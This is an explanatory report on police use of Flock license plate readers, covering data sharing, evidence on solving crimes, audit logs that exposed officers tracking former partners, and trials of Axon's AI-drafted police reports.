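Much of the sharing is legal. Round Rock's police chose to share their data widely, although they lack written agreements with some of the agencies. Alpharetta, a suburb of Atlanta, shared data with more than 2,000 organizations, including colleges, airports and Florida's wildlife commission. Most residents probably wouldn't expect a camera on their street to help a wildlife officer in another state.

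Police also use the cameras for minor matters. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* describes how an officer in Bow Mar, Colorado, gave Chrisanna Elser a summons accusing her of stealing a package because a camera had recorded her truck in town around the time of the theft. The camera had read her plate correctly, but the officer declined to look at video Elser had showing that she wasn't involved. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before police dropped the case. The officer had treated a lead as proof, as police did in several of the wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches.

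In Brown County, Wisconsin, deputies used the network to find Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The search also showed that he had made several trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. Deputies cited those trips and a claimed smell of marijuana as grounds to search his car. Plate readers are an obvious way to find a wanted man, but using his legal travel to justify a drug search is use drift.

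These are individual cases, and nobody has reliable figures on how many searches concern minor offenses, partly because of poor record keeping. In Austin, 10 to 20 percent of searches lacked the clear reason or case number that city rules required, according to The Barbed Wire. A policy that allows searches for any "criminal investigation" covers a stolen package as well as a murder. Virginia's law instead limits plate readers to certain kinds of criminal cases, which gives an auditor a standard to check searches against. However, research cited by the University of Washington report suggests that police regularly violate the law.

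### Do plate readers solve crimes?

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* claims that police use Flock to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees based the study on a 2023 survey of the company's customers. One of the two academics who oversaw the work, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later distanced himself from it, saying "I personally would have done things much differently" in 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. He also said that he and his colleague had joined late and that he was concerned about how Flock framed the research, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime…* (2024).

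Even with perfect records, such a count would include cases that police could have solved anyway, as with face recognition. A detective may look up a plate after a witness has already named the driver. Local figures have the same weakness. The San Diego Police Department's *Amended ALPR Annual Report* (2025) credits plate readers with a critical role in 208 arrests and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles in a year. An audit in Austin counted 165 arrests from 75 million scans. Because a scan costs almost nothing, the small share of scans that lead to arrests matters less than how many of the 165 people police would have missed without the readers.

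Studies with comparison groups find more modest benefits. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined a network of nearly 100 fixed readers in one city. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the cameras arrived, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

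The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. They describe it in City Journal. They compared 216 agencies that had installed fixed cameras with about 1,800 that had not, and reported four main results:

- Vehicle theft fell by about 11 percent in the year after the cameras went live, relative to the comparison agencies.
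- Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount.
- The share of vehicle thefts that police solved rose by about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras were active.
- Police did not recover more stolen cars, but owners whose cars did turn up typically got them back about six hours sooner.

The drop in thefts would be a substantial benefit if the cameras caused it. Other property crime did not fall in the same way, so a general decline in crime is an unlikely explanation. But departments often buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, as the authors acknowledge, and such a campaign could reduce those thefts without affecting other crimes. The 16 percent rise in solved cases is small in absolute terms. Police nationwide made arrests in only 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts in 2023, so a rise of that size would bring the figure to about 9.5 percent.

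Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) states that the company supplied data on when cameras went live but did not pay for the research or shape its results. That is a clear improvement on Flock's own survey.

None of these studies tests whether sharing data nationwide adds anything to what a city gets from its own cameras. Sharing has clearly helped in some cases. After a shooting spree in Austin, which had ended its own Flock contract, cameras in nearby Manor helped police find the suspects. That case supports sharing with neighbors more than sharing with a thousand agencies.

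### Flock changes the settings

Flock says that "local communities, not Flock, decide their sharing rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It has also changed its software several times since 2025 to make those rules easier to follow. The table draws on a message to California police from Flock Safety (2026), the company's earlier statement *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), and the Associated Press report by Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*.

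| When | Change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2025 | California agencies can no longer share with federal or out-of-state agencies | A California agency can still search for an outsider |
| July 2025 | In California, the software blocks searches whose wording refers to immigration or reproductive care | An officer can enter a vaguer reason |
| August 2025 | Flock stops adding federal users to statewide and national lookups | Agencies in many states can still share with them directly |
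| By January 2027 | Every search needs a case number, except in emergencies | An officer can enter the number of an unrelated case |
| By January 2027 | Standard storage time falls from 30 days to 7 | Police can keep data longer as evidence in a case |

Flock also announced in August 2026 that customers could choose the offenses for which outside agencies may search their data. A city could allow searches for murder suspects but not for immigration enforcement. This gives cities more control, but the limits work only if outside officers enter the correct offense.

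The earlier changes did not prevent the later problems. Most of San Francisco's improper searches took place after Flock cut off out-of-state sharing in California. The cutoff did not stop them because they came through an approved agency inside the state. In Mountain View, statewide sharing stayed on for months after Flock fixed national sharing, because statewide sharing broke the city's policy but not necessarily state law. Pflugerville had chosen the right settings, but the city says they did not work. A city can rely on a setting only if someone other than the vendor can test it. The University of Washington researchers report that Flock, unlike its major competitors, has refused to let independent security analysts test its devices.

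Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, called the August changes "window dressing" because police still decide whom to search for. The firm's model law would require a warrant for location records more than 24 hours old, with exceptions for stolen vehicles and emergencies. A judge would then have to approve a search like the one for the woman in Texas before police ran it, whereas an audit can only find it afterward. The requirement would also slow some legitimate investigations. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution requires a warrant for plate data. In 2026, however, it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain location history from a company such as Google for every phone in an area.

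### Leaving, staying and changing vendors

More than 50 agencies or local governments canceled, suspended or rejected plate reader contracts or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a count by DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras. Some officials dropped the company because they no longer trusted it. Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) reported that the city's police chief, Mike Canfield, said the cameras had shown "clear value" but that he had lost confidence in "this particular vendor." The council ended the contract in February 2026. Pflugerville's council voted unanimously to drop the company, although its police chief also called the technology valuable.

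Other police chiefs gave up the cameras because of what had happened elsewhere. Manor's chief told KUT News that police had to defend the company and explain misuse by other agencies. "It seemed like it was always on us," he said. A department that joins a shared network can follow every rule and still lose public support when another department doesn't.

Cities that kept the cameras mostly argued that they were too useful to lose. Round Rock's chief said he had an obligation to hold criminals accountable and would keep the cameras unless the city council told him otherwise. San Francisco kept its system and blamed the regional center. Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract in August 2026 despite widespread opposition but imposed new oversight on Flock for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Los Angeles police were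 negotiating a new contract with Flock after halting access over data sharing.

Drivers remain in the network after their city cancels its contract. Austin's police no longer have direct access to Flock's database, but shopping malls, homeowner associations and stores such as Home Depot still have Flock cameras in the city. The state police also run cameras along state roads there and share the data with more than 200 Texas agencies, and with Austin's police in some joint investigations. The city council can control its own police department's cameras, but not these private and state cameras.

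Some cities may switch to another company, as Mountain View considered doing before it ended its contract. Mackenzie Rhine, an attorney with EFF, expects a competitor to offer much the same service with "better PR." Whether a switch gives a city more control depends largely on the new contract. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board found that Flock's proposed terms let the company keep anonymized data derived from the city's records forever, and a different vendor could ask for the same right.

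A better contract could require the city's written consent before the vendor changes any sharing setting, make the vendor keep complete search logs, and let an outsider test whether the settings work. Those terms would address what went wrong in Mountain View and Pflugerville, but they would not have prevented San Francisco's improper searches, because an analyst with permission to search a database can run a search for someone else, whichever company runs it.

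## License plate readers, 2025–2026: what search logs caught and missed

Sharing settings cannot stop an officer who is allowed to search the cameras from misusing that access. To catch misuse, police rely on the audit log, which automatically records who searched the system, when, for which plate and for what stated reason. Logs have supplied evidence against dozens of officers who used plate readers to follow people they knew. But in many of those cases, the officer had run hundreds or thousands of searches before anyone checked the log.

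### What a log entry shows

Flock's software keeps a log of each agency's searches. The website Have I Been Flocked? collects these logs, and its guide, *How to Request Audit Logs*, lists their fields. The table shows the main fields with an invented entry.

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | J. Smith | Compare the search with the officer's duties |
| Time of search | March 3, 2:14 a.m. | Check whether the officer was on shift |
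| Plate | ABC 1234 | Count repeat searches and find out who owns the car |
| Period searched | Past 30 days | See how much of the driver's travel the officer asked for |
| Cameras searched | 6,000 | See how far the search reached |
| Reason | "inv" | Very little |
| Case number | Blank | If there is one, check whether the plate appears in the case file |

A single entry like this doesn't prove misuse. "Inv" presumably means "investigation," and detectives do work at night. But a supervisor has good reason to ask questions if an officer has searched for the same plate 40 times in two months, mostly off duty and without a case number.

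The number of searches alone can mislead a reviewer. In July 2025, several officers in Norfolk, Virginia, ran nearly 900 searches for one car during a manhunt after its driver hit an officer while fleeing. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, ran fewer searches, about 600, but he ran them alone over about 13 months, looking for his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter.

### "123" and "inv"

Since July 2025, Virginia has required officers to give a reason for every plate search. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism reviewed 200,000 searches from nearly 150 agencies in the law's first months. Officers often entered a single word or an abbreviation such as "inv," "CJ" or "T," according to WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear*.

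During the Norfolk manhunt, officers looking for the same car entered search reasons that included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "suspicious," "NPD" and "123." They had a good reason to search, but nobody could have learned it from the entry "123."

Police entered some version of "suspicious" as the reason for more than 1,800 of the searches. These were less than 1 percent of the total, but one deputy in Northampton County ran more than 500 of them, on over 100 plates. The county's sheriff, David Doughty, agreed that the entries were too general. He said the deputy worked on drug cases and may have been checking the cars of possible buyers.

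That explanation may well be true, but no one can confirm it from the log. Doughty's office audits searches every month and had never referred a deputy for a violation, yet this deputy kept entering the same vague reasons from July to October.

Brad Lehmann, a criminal justice professor, suggested that many vague entries come from poor training or officers taking shortcuts with paperwork. That is probably right, and it makes misuse harder to find, because a dishonest officer who types "inv" doesn't stand out when honest officers routinely type it too.

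The Institute for Justice, a law firm that wants police to get warrants for plate searches, found a similar problem through a lawsuit against Norfolk. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries ("cj," "stolen" and "inv") made up nearly a third of the city's 230,000 searches over two years. Of the three, only "stolen" names a crime. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

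In December 2025, Flock Safety began requiring officers to choose an offense from a list before each search. This makes the log easier to sort, but an officer searching for personal reasons can pick an offense as easily as type "inv."

### Officers who tracked people they knew

A Washington Post investigation counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Forty-six cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, police or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the investigation in August 2026, as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*.

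A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called this "an infinitesimally small number" of officers. Flock has about 140,000 active users, so 46 cases is about one user in 3,000. That counts only users whom authorities have accused, and the share who have misused the system could be much larger if few agencies read their logs.

The Braselton case shows that a search log can contain evidence of misuse for months without protecting anyone. Marci Bakely broke up with Michael Steffman, the town's police chief, in late 2023. He kept sending her messages about where she had been, and she had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. In July 2024 he told her he had looked her up on a "Flock camera" and promised not to do it again. She later entered her plate on the Have I Been Flocked? website and found hundreds of searches, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m.

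Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025. A judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but denied it, saying there was no evidence to support current allegations of stalking. The county sheriff's office referred the case to state investigators, who arrested Steffman that November on charges that included stalking and misuse of a plate reader. He died in April 2026, before trial.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited investigators' use of the logs in the case as proof that the safeguards work. The logs did help once someone was investigating. But the head of the department that kept them was the one misusing the system, so an internal audit would have depended on his own staff reporting him.

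### How the cases came to light

The Institute for Justice also keeps a list of officers accused of using plate readers to track romantic interests. The list had 90 entries by November 2026. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases, and that most came to light after victims reported the officers. This table counts the ways the cases came to light, as given in the list.

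| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| An audit | 6 |
| A reporter's question or analysis | 5 |
| A victim's complaint or request for a court order | 4 |
| A victim's search on Have I Been Flocked? | 2 |
| Not stated | 73 |

The list can't confirm that most cases came to light through victims, because 73 entries leave the source blank, although the Institute for Justice drew on news reports with more detail than its short entries. Audits are the most common single source among the other 17 cases, but 11 of the 17 came to light because of someone outside the police. Agencies may also be more willing to announce a case when their own audit found it.

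Audits have caught other kinds of misuse. In September 2026, the Institute for Justice's wider database listed 197 incidents, including personal searches, camera errors and improper data sharing. The institute credits audits with finding suspicious searches in Lynn, Massachusetts, and Channahon, Illinois, among other places.

Some officers searched so often that even an occasional look at the log should have raised questions. A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for allegedly running more than 6,000 illegal searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

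A log can also point to the wrong person, because it records which account ran a search, not who was using it. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Internal investigators can misuse the system too. In Milwaukee, the detective assigned to investigate one officer's plate searches was later charged with misconduct over his own searches.

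### Automatic scanning

Langley told the Post that some misuse is inevitable and that Flock's job is to help police catch it. "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions," he said. In April 2026 the company launched an optional feature, announced in Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026), that scans an agency's log and alerts supervisors to unusual activity. It looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. Techlicious adds that it can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers.

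Flock said the feature had flagged signs of misconduct by five officers in Albany, Georgia, whom the police department then fired. But only about one in four agencies had turned it on when the Post asked, and a little over a third had by mid-August.

In August, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock would require every law enforcement customer to use the feature by the end of the year. If a user's activity meets set criteria for abnormal behavior, the software will also suspend the user's access until an administrator has reviewed the searches.

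This should help with the most obvious cases, since a computer can read every entry, which a supervisor can't do, but it's unclear how much. The ACLU argues that no one can tell from arrests alone whether the feature catches 95 percent of violators or far fewer, because nobody knows how many violators there are. An agency could get a rough estimate by having a few officers run fake stalking searches and counting how many the feature flags.

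The feature also depends on whoever reviews the flags. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* says many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce them. In a small police department, the administrator who can restore a suspended account might be the chief, as in Braselton, or a friend of the officer. Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate* notes that the new requirement doesn't cover Flock's private customers.

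### What outsiders can still see

Flock has made it harder for anyone outside an agency to spot misuse. Each agency gets a log of its own searches and a network log of searches that other agencies ran on its cameras. In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and plate numbers from the network logs, though agencies can still see both in the logs of their own officers' searches. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) criticizes the change.

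Flock said the change protected "officer safety," according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. The logs did pose a privacy problem. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that a handful of police departments had released logs without hiding the plates, which exposed many active investigations and millions of people police had searched for. A suspect could have used those logs to learn that police were looking for him.

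But victims in Milwaukee and in Stow, Massachusetts, were able to look up their own plates, which is how they found out that officers were tracking them. A state office could protect both interests by holding the full logs and answering car owners' questions about their own plates, with a delay for open investigations.

Reporters can still find suspicious patterns when agencies release their own logs. Journalists at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, noticed unusual searches in audit data from one sheriff's office, and their discovery led to the arrest of a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

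### What Los Angeles police recorded

Search logs cover only officers' plate lookups, so police need a separate record of what happened after each hot list alert. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined these records for August and September 2025. Poor records prevented firm conclusions, as they had in the 2019 review of the department's crime forecasting.

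| What the inspector general counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plates read by all the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Different plates that set off alerts from in-car cameras | 5,911 |
| Alerts marked "no action taken" | 4,575 |
| Alerts where the recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Correct plate matches on cars that were not stolen | 161 |
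| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| Pursuits | 9 |

The readers helped police recover 337 stolen cars in two months, although police might have found some of them anyway. This was a real benefit to the owners, and most of the arrests were for stealing or taking vehicles.

The software automatically records "No action taken" if an officer selects nothing, so the 4,575 alerts with that label may include ones that came in while officers were busy with another call, ones officers decided not to respond to, and ones they acted on without updating the entry.

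The 161 correct matches on cars that were not stolen drew the most attention. The camera had read each plate correctly, but the hot list was wrong, which can happen when an owner gets a car back and nobody removes the plate from the list. The police department said such errors generally come from delays by other agencies or vehicle owners.

The inspector general counted 161 alerts but did not report how many led to a stop. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. Under department policy, officers are supposed to try to verify an alert before stopping a car, so some may have found the mistake on their computer and not stopped the driver.

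The figures also don't give an error rate. Dividing the 161 wrong alerts by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7 percent, while dividing them by the sum of wrong alerts and the 337 recoveries gives 32 percent. Neither result is reliable, because the 4,575 alerts with no recorded action could include more mistakes or recoveries. The categories also overlap, since the four largest add up to more than 5,911. The 210.6 million reads came from every camera, but the outcomes came only from in-car cameras. The software for the 140 cameras on car roofs doesn't record what officers did.

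Better records are important because these stops can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest, officers used high-risk tactics, which typically means calling for backup, drawing their guns and ordering people out of the car. An innocent driver whose plate is still on the list could face the same treatment.

Other error figures for plate readers are just as hard to compare. Langley claims fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, but this excludes errors that nobody reports, as does the vendor's accuracy rate for ShotSpotter. According to the Institute for Justice's database, cameras in Roseville, California, misread the plate in 71 percent of 1,427 alerts over two years. That is one city, and the software may have improved since, but an agency that relied on Flock's figure would not expect an error rate close to that.

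### Missing audits and missing agreements

Los Angeles police had rules for checking plate searches but rarely applied them in a way that could catch misuse. Policy required the department's Audit Division to run periodic audits, but it had issued only one report, in 2022, which found that the department had not shut down some inactive accounts.

The technology bureau checked search terms every month but did not formally document the checks. It designed them to test compliance with paperwork rules, not to find misconduct. When the inspector general asked about immigration enforcement, the bureau searched for the words "immigration" and "ICE" and found neither. This is only weak evidence that no such searches took place, because an officer who wanted to hide one would not have typed either word. Officers also entered case details in free text, so auditors had to do much more work to spot a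 problem.

The department lacked control over its vendors too. Axon supplied the readers in about 1,500 patrol cars and relied on Flock's software to make their data searchable. The department had no written agreement with either company on how Flock would protect that data, and the inspector general could not establish what access Flock had. The department's 2023 agreement with Flock let the company use recordings and data for any purpose. Nobody had signed the space for the city attorney's approval in the agreement for another 50 cameras, which were on loan after the January 2025 Palisades fire.

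In 2020, California's state auditor told the department to add data safeguards to its vendor contracts. The inspector general repeated that advice six years later. He also recommended annual audits, a standard way to record stops that follow alerts, and a halt to new cameras and contracts until the public had been heard. To close the gap left by free equipment, he recommended requiring the police commission to approve every vendor agreement, whatever its cost.

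### The Los Angeles contract

The report came out on Friday, July 10, 2026. By the next day, the police department had announced that it would stop using Flock, whose agreement had expired. The department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, cited "serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues" (Rogelberg, 2026, *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*).

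The commission approved the inspector general's recommendations on July 14, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (MyNewsLA, 2026). By then the department was negotiating a new agreement. It wanted to own all the camera data and to bar Flock from sharing it or using it to train AI. Flock called the lapse a "surprise" and hoped to resume the partnership. *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026) reported that the talks were still going on nine days later.

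The withdrawal still matters despite the talks. A city has more bargaining power when it has stopped using a product, and these terms would fix some of the problems in the report. But Flock supplied only 138 of the department's roughly 1,950 cameras, and a better contract with Flock would not improve the department's audits or its records of what officers do after an alert.

### Audits in Chandler, Pasadena and Surprise

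An audit can also work as intended and still lead a city to end its program. In August 2026, Chandler, Arizona, found a use of its Flock system that "could not be explained through standard police action," its first such finding in three years. The city's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) presents this as proof that the audits worked. The officer under investigation resigned, and the city gave up its 40 cameras while it worked on stricter rules.

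An audit in Pasadena, California, found no misuse. It linked searches to legitimate investigations and confirmed that the system had logged them all, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). Such a result is more reassuring if auditors compared the searches with case files, because that can catch a false reason for a search that they would probably miss by reading only the log.

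An audit led to a false alarm in Surprise, a city near Phoenix. On August 12, 2026, the city suspended its plate readers and put an officer on leave because the audit had found an anomaly. It canceled its Flock contract the next day, while the investigation was still open, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise cancels Flock contract, asks company to remove all equipment* (2026). Two weeks later, the police cleared the officer, who had opened the system through a browser bookmark. Each time the officer used the bookmark, the log made it look as if the officer had searched for the same car again, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*.

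The same glitch could inflate search totals in other cases, so investigators should check what caused a high count before treating it as proof of obsession. Automatic lockouts will make quick reviews more important, because software that suspends officers for repeated searches might have suspended this officer.

Surprise, Arizona, may have had other reasons to cancel. Several cities in the state were dealing with plate reader controversies that month, and Tempe ended its contract without finding any misuse. Still, these decisions could discourage thorough audits. If a city drops the cameras as soon as an audit finds a problem, a police chief who wants to keep them has a reason not to look hard for problems.

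### Which reforms would help

The simplest reform is to require a case number for each search. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that this would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a department that cares enough to check. In Joplin, Missouri, fewer than 3 percent of searches were linked to a criminal case, according to a local group that opposes the cameras.

An officer can enter an unrelated case number, so someone also has to check that the plate belongs to the case. Software could do this for most searches. Officers can enter a false reason too. A Wisconsin officer, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly labeled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. Flock will flag any search that skips the case number because of an emergency, so agencies will also need to watch how often officers claim emergencies.

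Thirteen states require police to audit their officers' plate searches, according to the Policing Project. But Los Angeles also required audits in its own policy, and it produced only one report. *Calif. law enforcement groups propose ALPR policy framework* (Putman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three California law enforcement groups proposed audits by the state justice department, annual certification, and a new criminal offense for misuse. The proposal is promising, partly because it comes from the police themselves. State auditors would also be harder to ignore, since they would not work for the chief whose department they were checking.

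At least eight states have made plate reader misuse a crime. Without such a law, even clear evidence of misuse may not lead to charges. An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general decided he could not prove a crime, partly because Idaho has no separate offense for misusing a plate reader.

Georgia does have such a law, and 21 of the 90 cases on the Institute for Justice's list come from there. This could be because the law makes police and prosecutors take misuse more seriously, or because Georgia has a lot of cameras. The cases also suggest that the law has not deterred everyone, which is unsurprising if officers don't expect anyone to read the log.

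A warrant requirement would go further, since Steffman would have had to lie to a judge, probably more than once, to follow Bakely. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and technology vendors, argues that officers usually need plate information quickly. An exception for emergencies would cover a case like the Norfolk manhunt, but not most routine searches. Norfolk's officers ran more than 300 searches a day on average, far more than judges could review carefully, so police would have to search much less often.

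In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Norfolk's license plate cameras did not violate drivers' privacy rights, but warned that this could change as the technology expands. The Institute for Justice said it would appeal.

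## AI-written reports and more autonomous police tools, 2024–2026

Prosecutors and judges learn about most cases from the officer's written report. Since 2024, software has drafted some of these reports. The best-known product is Draft One, which the body camera company Axon announced in April 2024. Axon promised that it would save officers time. The safeguard was again human review, since an officer has to check each draft and sign for it.

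### From recording to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a report:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it, so that a draft can be ready to generate after five minutes.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether police made an arrest.
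3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words. It leaves a marked gap where it needs information that the audio didn't contain.
5. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text and types their name under a statement that the report matches their own recollection.

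Draft One uses audio but not video, according to EFF. It can't describe a clenched fist unless someone mentions it, so Axon advises officers to say what they see out loud. It can also mistake background audio for part of the incident. In Heber City, Utah, it picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* and produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, according to Techdirt. Any officer would notice that error, but a wrong name or a misheard answer is easier to miss.

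Each agency chooses how strictly the software enforces the officer's review.

| Setting | What the agency can choose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked incidents | Felonies and arrests are off limits by default, but the agency can allow them | An officer can enter a different incident type, although the log shows this |
| Minimum edits | The officer must change 10 to 40 percent of the words, or only gets a warning | Moving words around counts as a change |
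| Planted errors | The software adds absurd sentences that the officer must delete | Deleting them doesn't show that the officer checked the facts |
| Disclosure text | The software adds a note that AI helped write the report | The officer can delete the note |

One of Axon's sample planted errors describes a spy network of highly trained squirrels. It catches officers who don't read the report at all, but an officer can spot it by skimming, without comparing the report with the recording.

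The signature step also has a gap, because an officer who copies text into another company's records system can take up to half the draft, in short pieces, before the software requires a signature. When an agency creates a new user role, people in that role can by default draft reports from transcripts but can't watch the videos, so they can't check a draft against the footage until an administrator grants them permission.

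Tekendra Parmar's reporting for Mother Jones, described in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), found that some departments have switched safeguards off and that many that were trying the software did not disclose it. EFF found that Axon had told one Colorado department about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

### The promised time saving

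Axon advertised that Draft One cut report writing time by 82 percent. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, and was based on officers' own estimates. The same department told KQED that reports took 8 minutes on average with the software and 23 without it, or about 65 percent less time. But officers may have chosen the software for their simplest reports, which would have been quick to write without it.

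A randomized trial avoids this problem. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested Draft One with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, after training in May 2024. They published their analysis plan in advance. The trial covered 755 reports, and the researchers measured the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it for review.

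Draft One did not save a statistically significant amount of time. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a standard error of 40 minutes, so the true effect could have been a large saving or a large loss. The estimate was probably this imprecise because officers left a few reports open for many hours. The researchers had calculated from past data that they needed about 700 reports to detect a 10-minute saving, but those data varied much less.

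Their other calculations are more informative because they reduce the influence of the extreme cases:

| Reports included | Estimated effect of Draft One | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All 755, on a logarithmic scale | 2 percent faster | 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower |
| All but the longest 5 percent | 3 minutes slower | 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower |
| Under four hours | 2 minutes slower | 6 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower |
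| Under one hour | Less than 1 minute slower | 3 minutes faster to 4 minutes slower |

These ranges are compatible with a small benefit but very hard to reconcile with an 82 percent saving. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

The narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property, and many already use templates for common offenses. Techdirt reports that officers using Draft One also spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material, fixing mistakes and adding missing facts. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," said Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who took part in the research. Nearly half of the officers who used the software still thought it saved time, which is a good reason not to rely on their estimates.

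The Manchester trial covered one department and an early version of the software, but police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience. They dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because, EFF reports, reviewing the drafts cut into the time officers saved. If a later version saves officers a lot of time, a department should check whether the software has improved or the officers have stopped reading the drafts carefully.

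### What supervisors notice

A report that takes longer to write might be worthwhile if it were better. To test whether Draft One improved reports, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomized trial to 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of about 22 years. Twenty of the reports came from officers using Draft One, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did not know which ones, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

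They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough that a typical report would move from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They found no reliable difference in overall quality, though the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read.

The accuracy result is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.038 and the study tested several kinds of rating. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, which may differ from how well it matched the recording.

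The approval rates are more worrying for human review. Supervisors considered the AI-assisted reports less complete, as expected, since the software cannot see, but they approved about 22 percent of the reports in both groups. A department therefore can't count on its sergeants to spot an AI-written report or to send it back when it is incomplete.

Police in Hertfordshire, England, had similar problems with ADA, an AI system they used to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, found small errors and omissions, and some of the errors were details the AI had invented. A witness statement should use the witness's own words, but ADA wrote in an academic style with words that witnesses don't normally use.

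The system helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers wrote better statements themselves. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Manchester trial, wrote in a summary quoted by the ACLU that the system added 18.5 minutes per incident. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird tested only the first version and expected the next one to do better.

### Why the missing drafts mattered

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and on records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One did not keep the text it generated. The officer edited the draft and pasted it into the report, and the original disappeared when the officer closed the window.

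Without the original draft, nobody could tell which words came from the software. Suppose a suspect says "yeah" while an officer is talking, only to show that he is listening, and the report states that he admitted the offense. The recording can show that the report is wrong, but the draft is needed to tell whether the software misinterpreted the conversation and the officer failed to correct it, or the officer added the admission, by mistake or as a lie.

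The loss also kept departments from checking across many cases how often officers corrected the drafts, or whether the software repeated the same mistake, because they had nothing to compare with the finished reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not even list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it required in each one.

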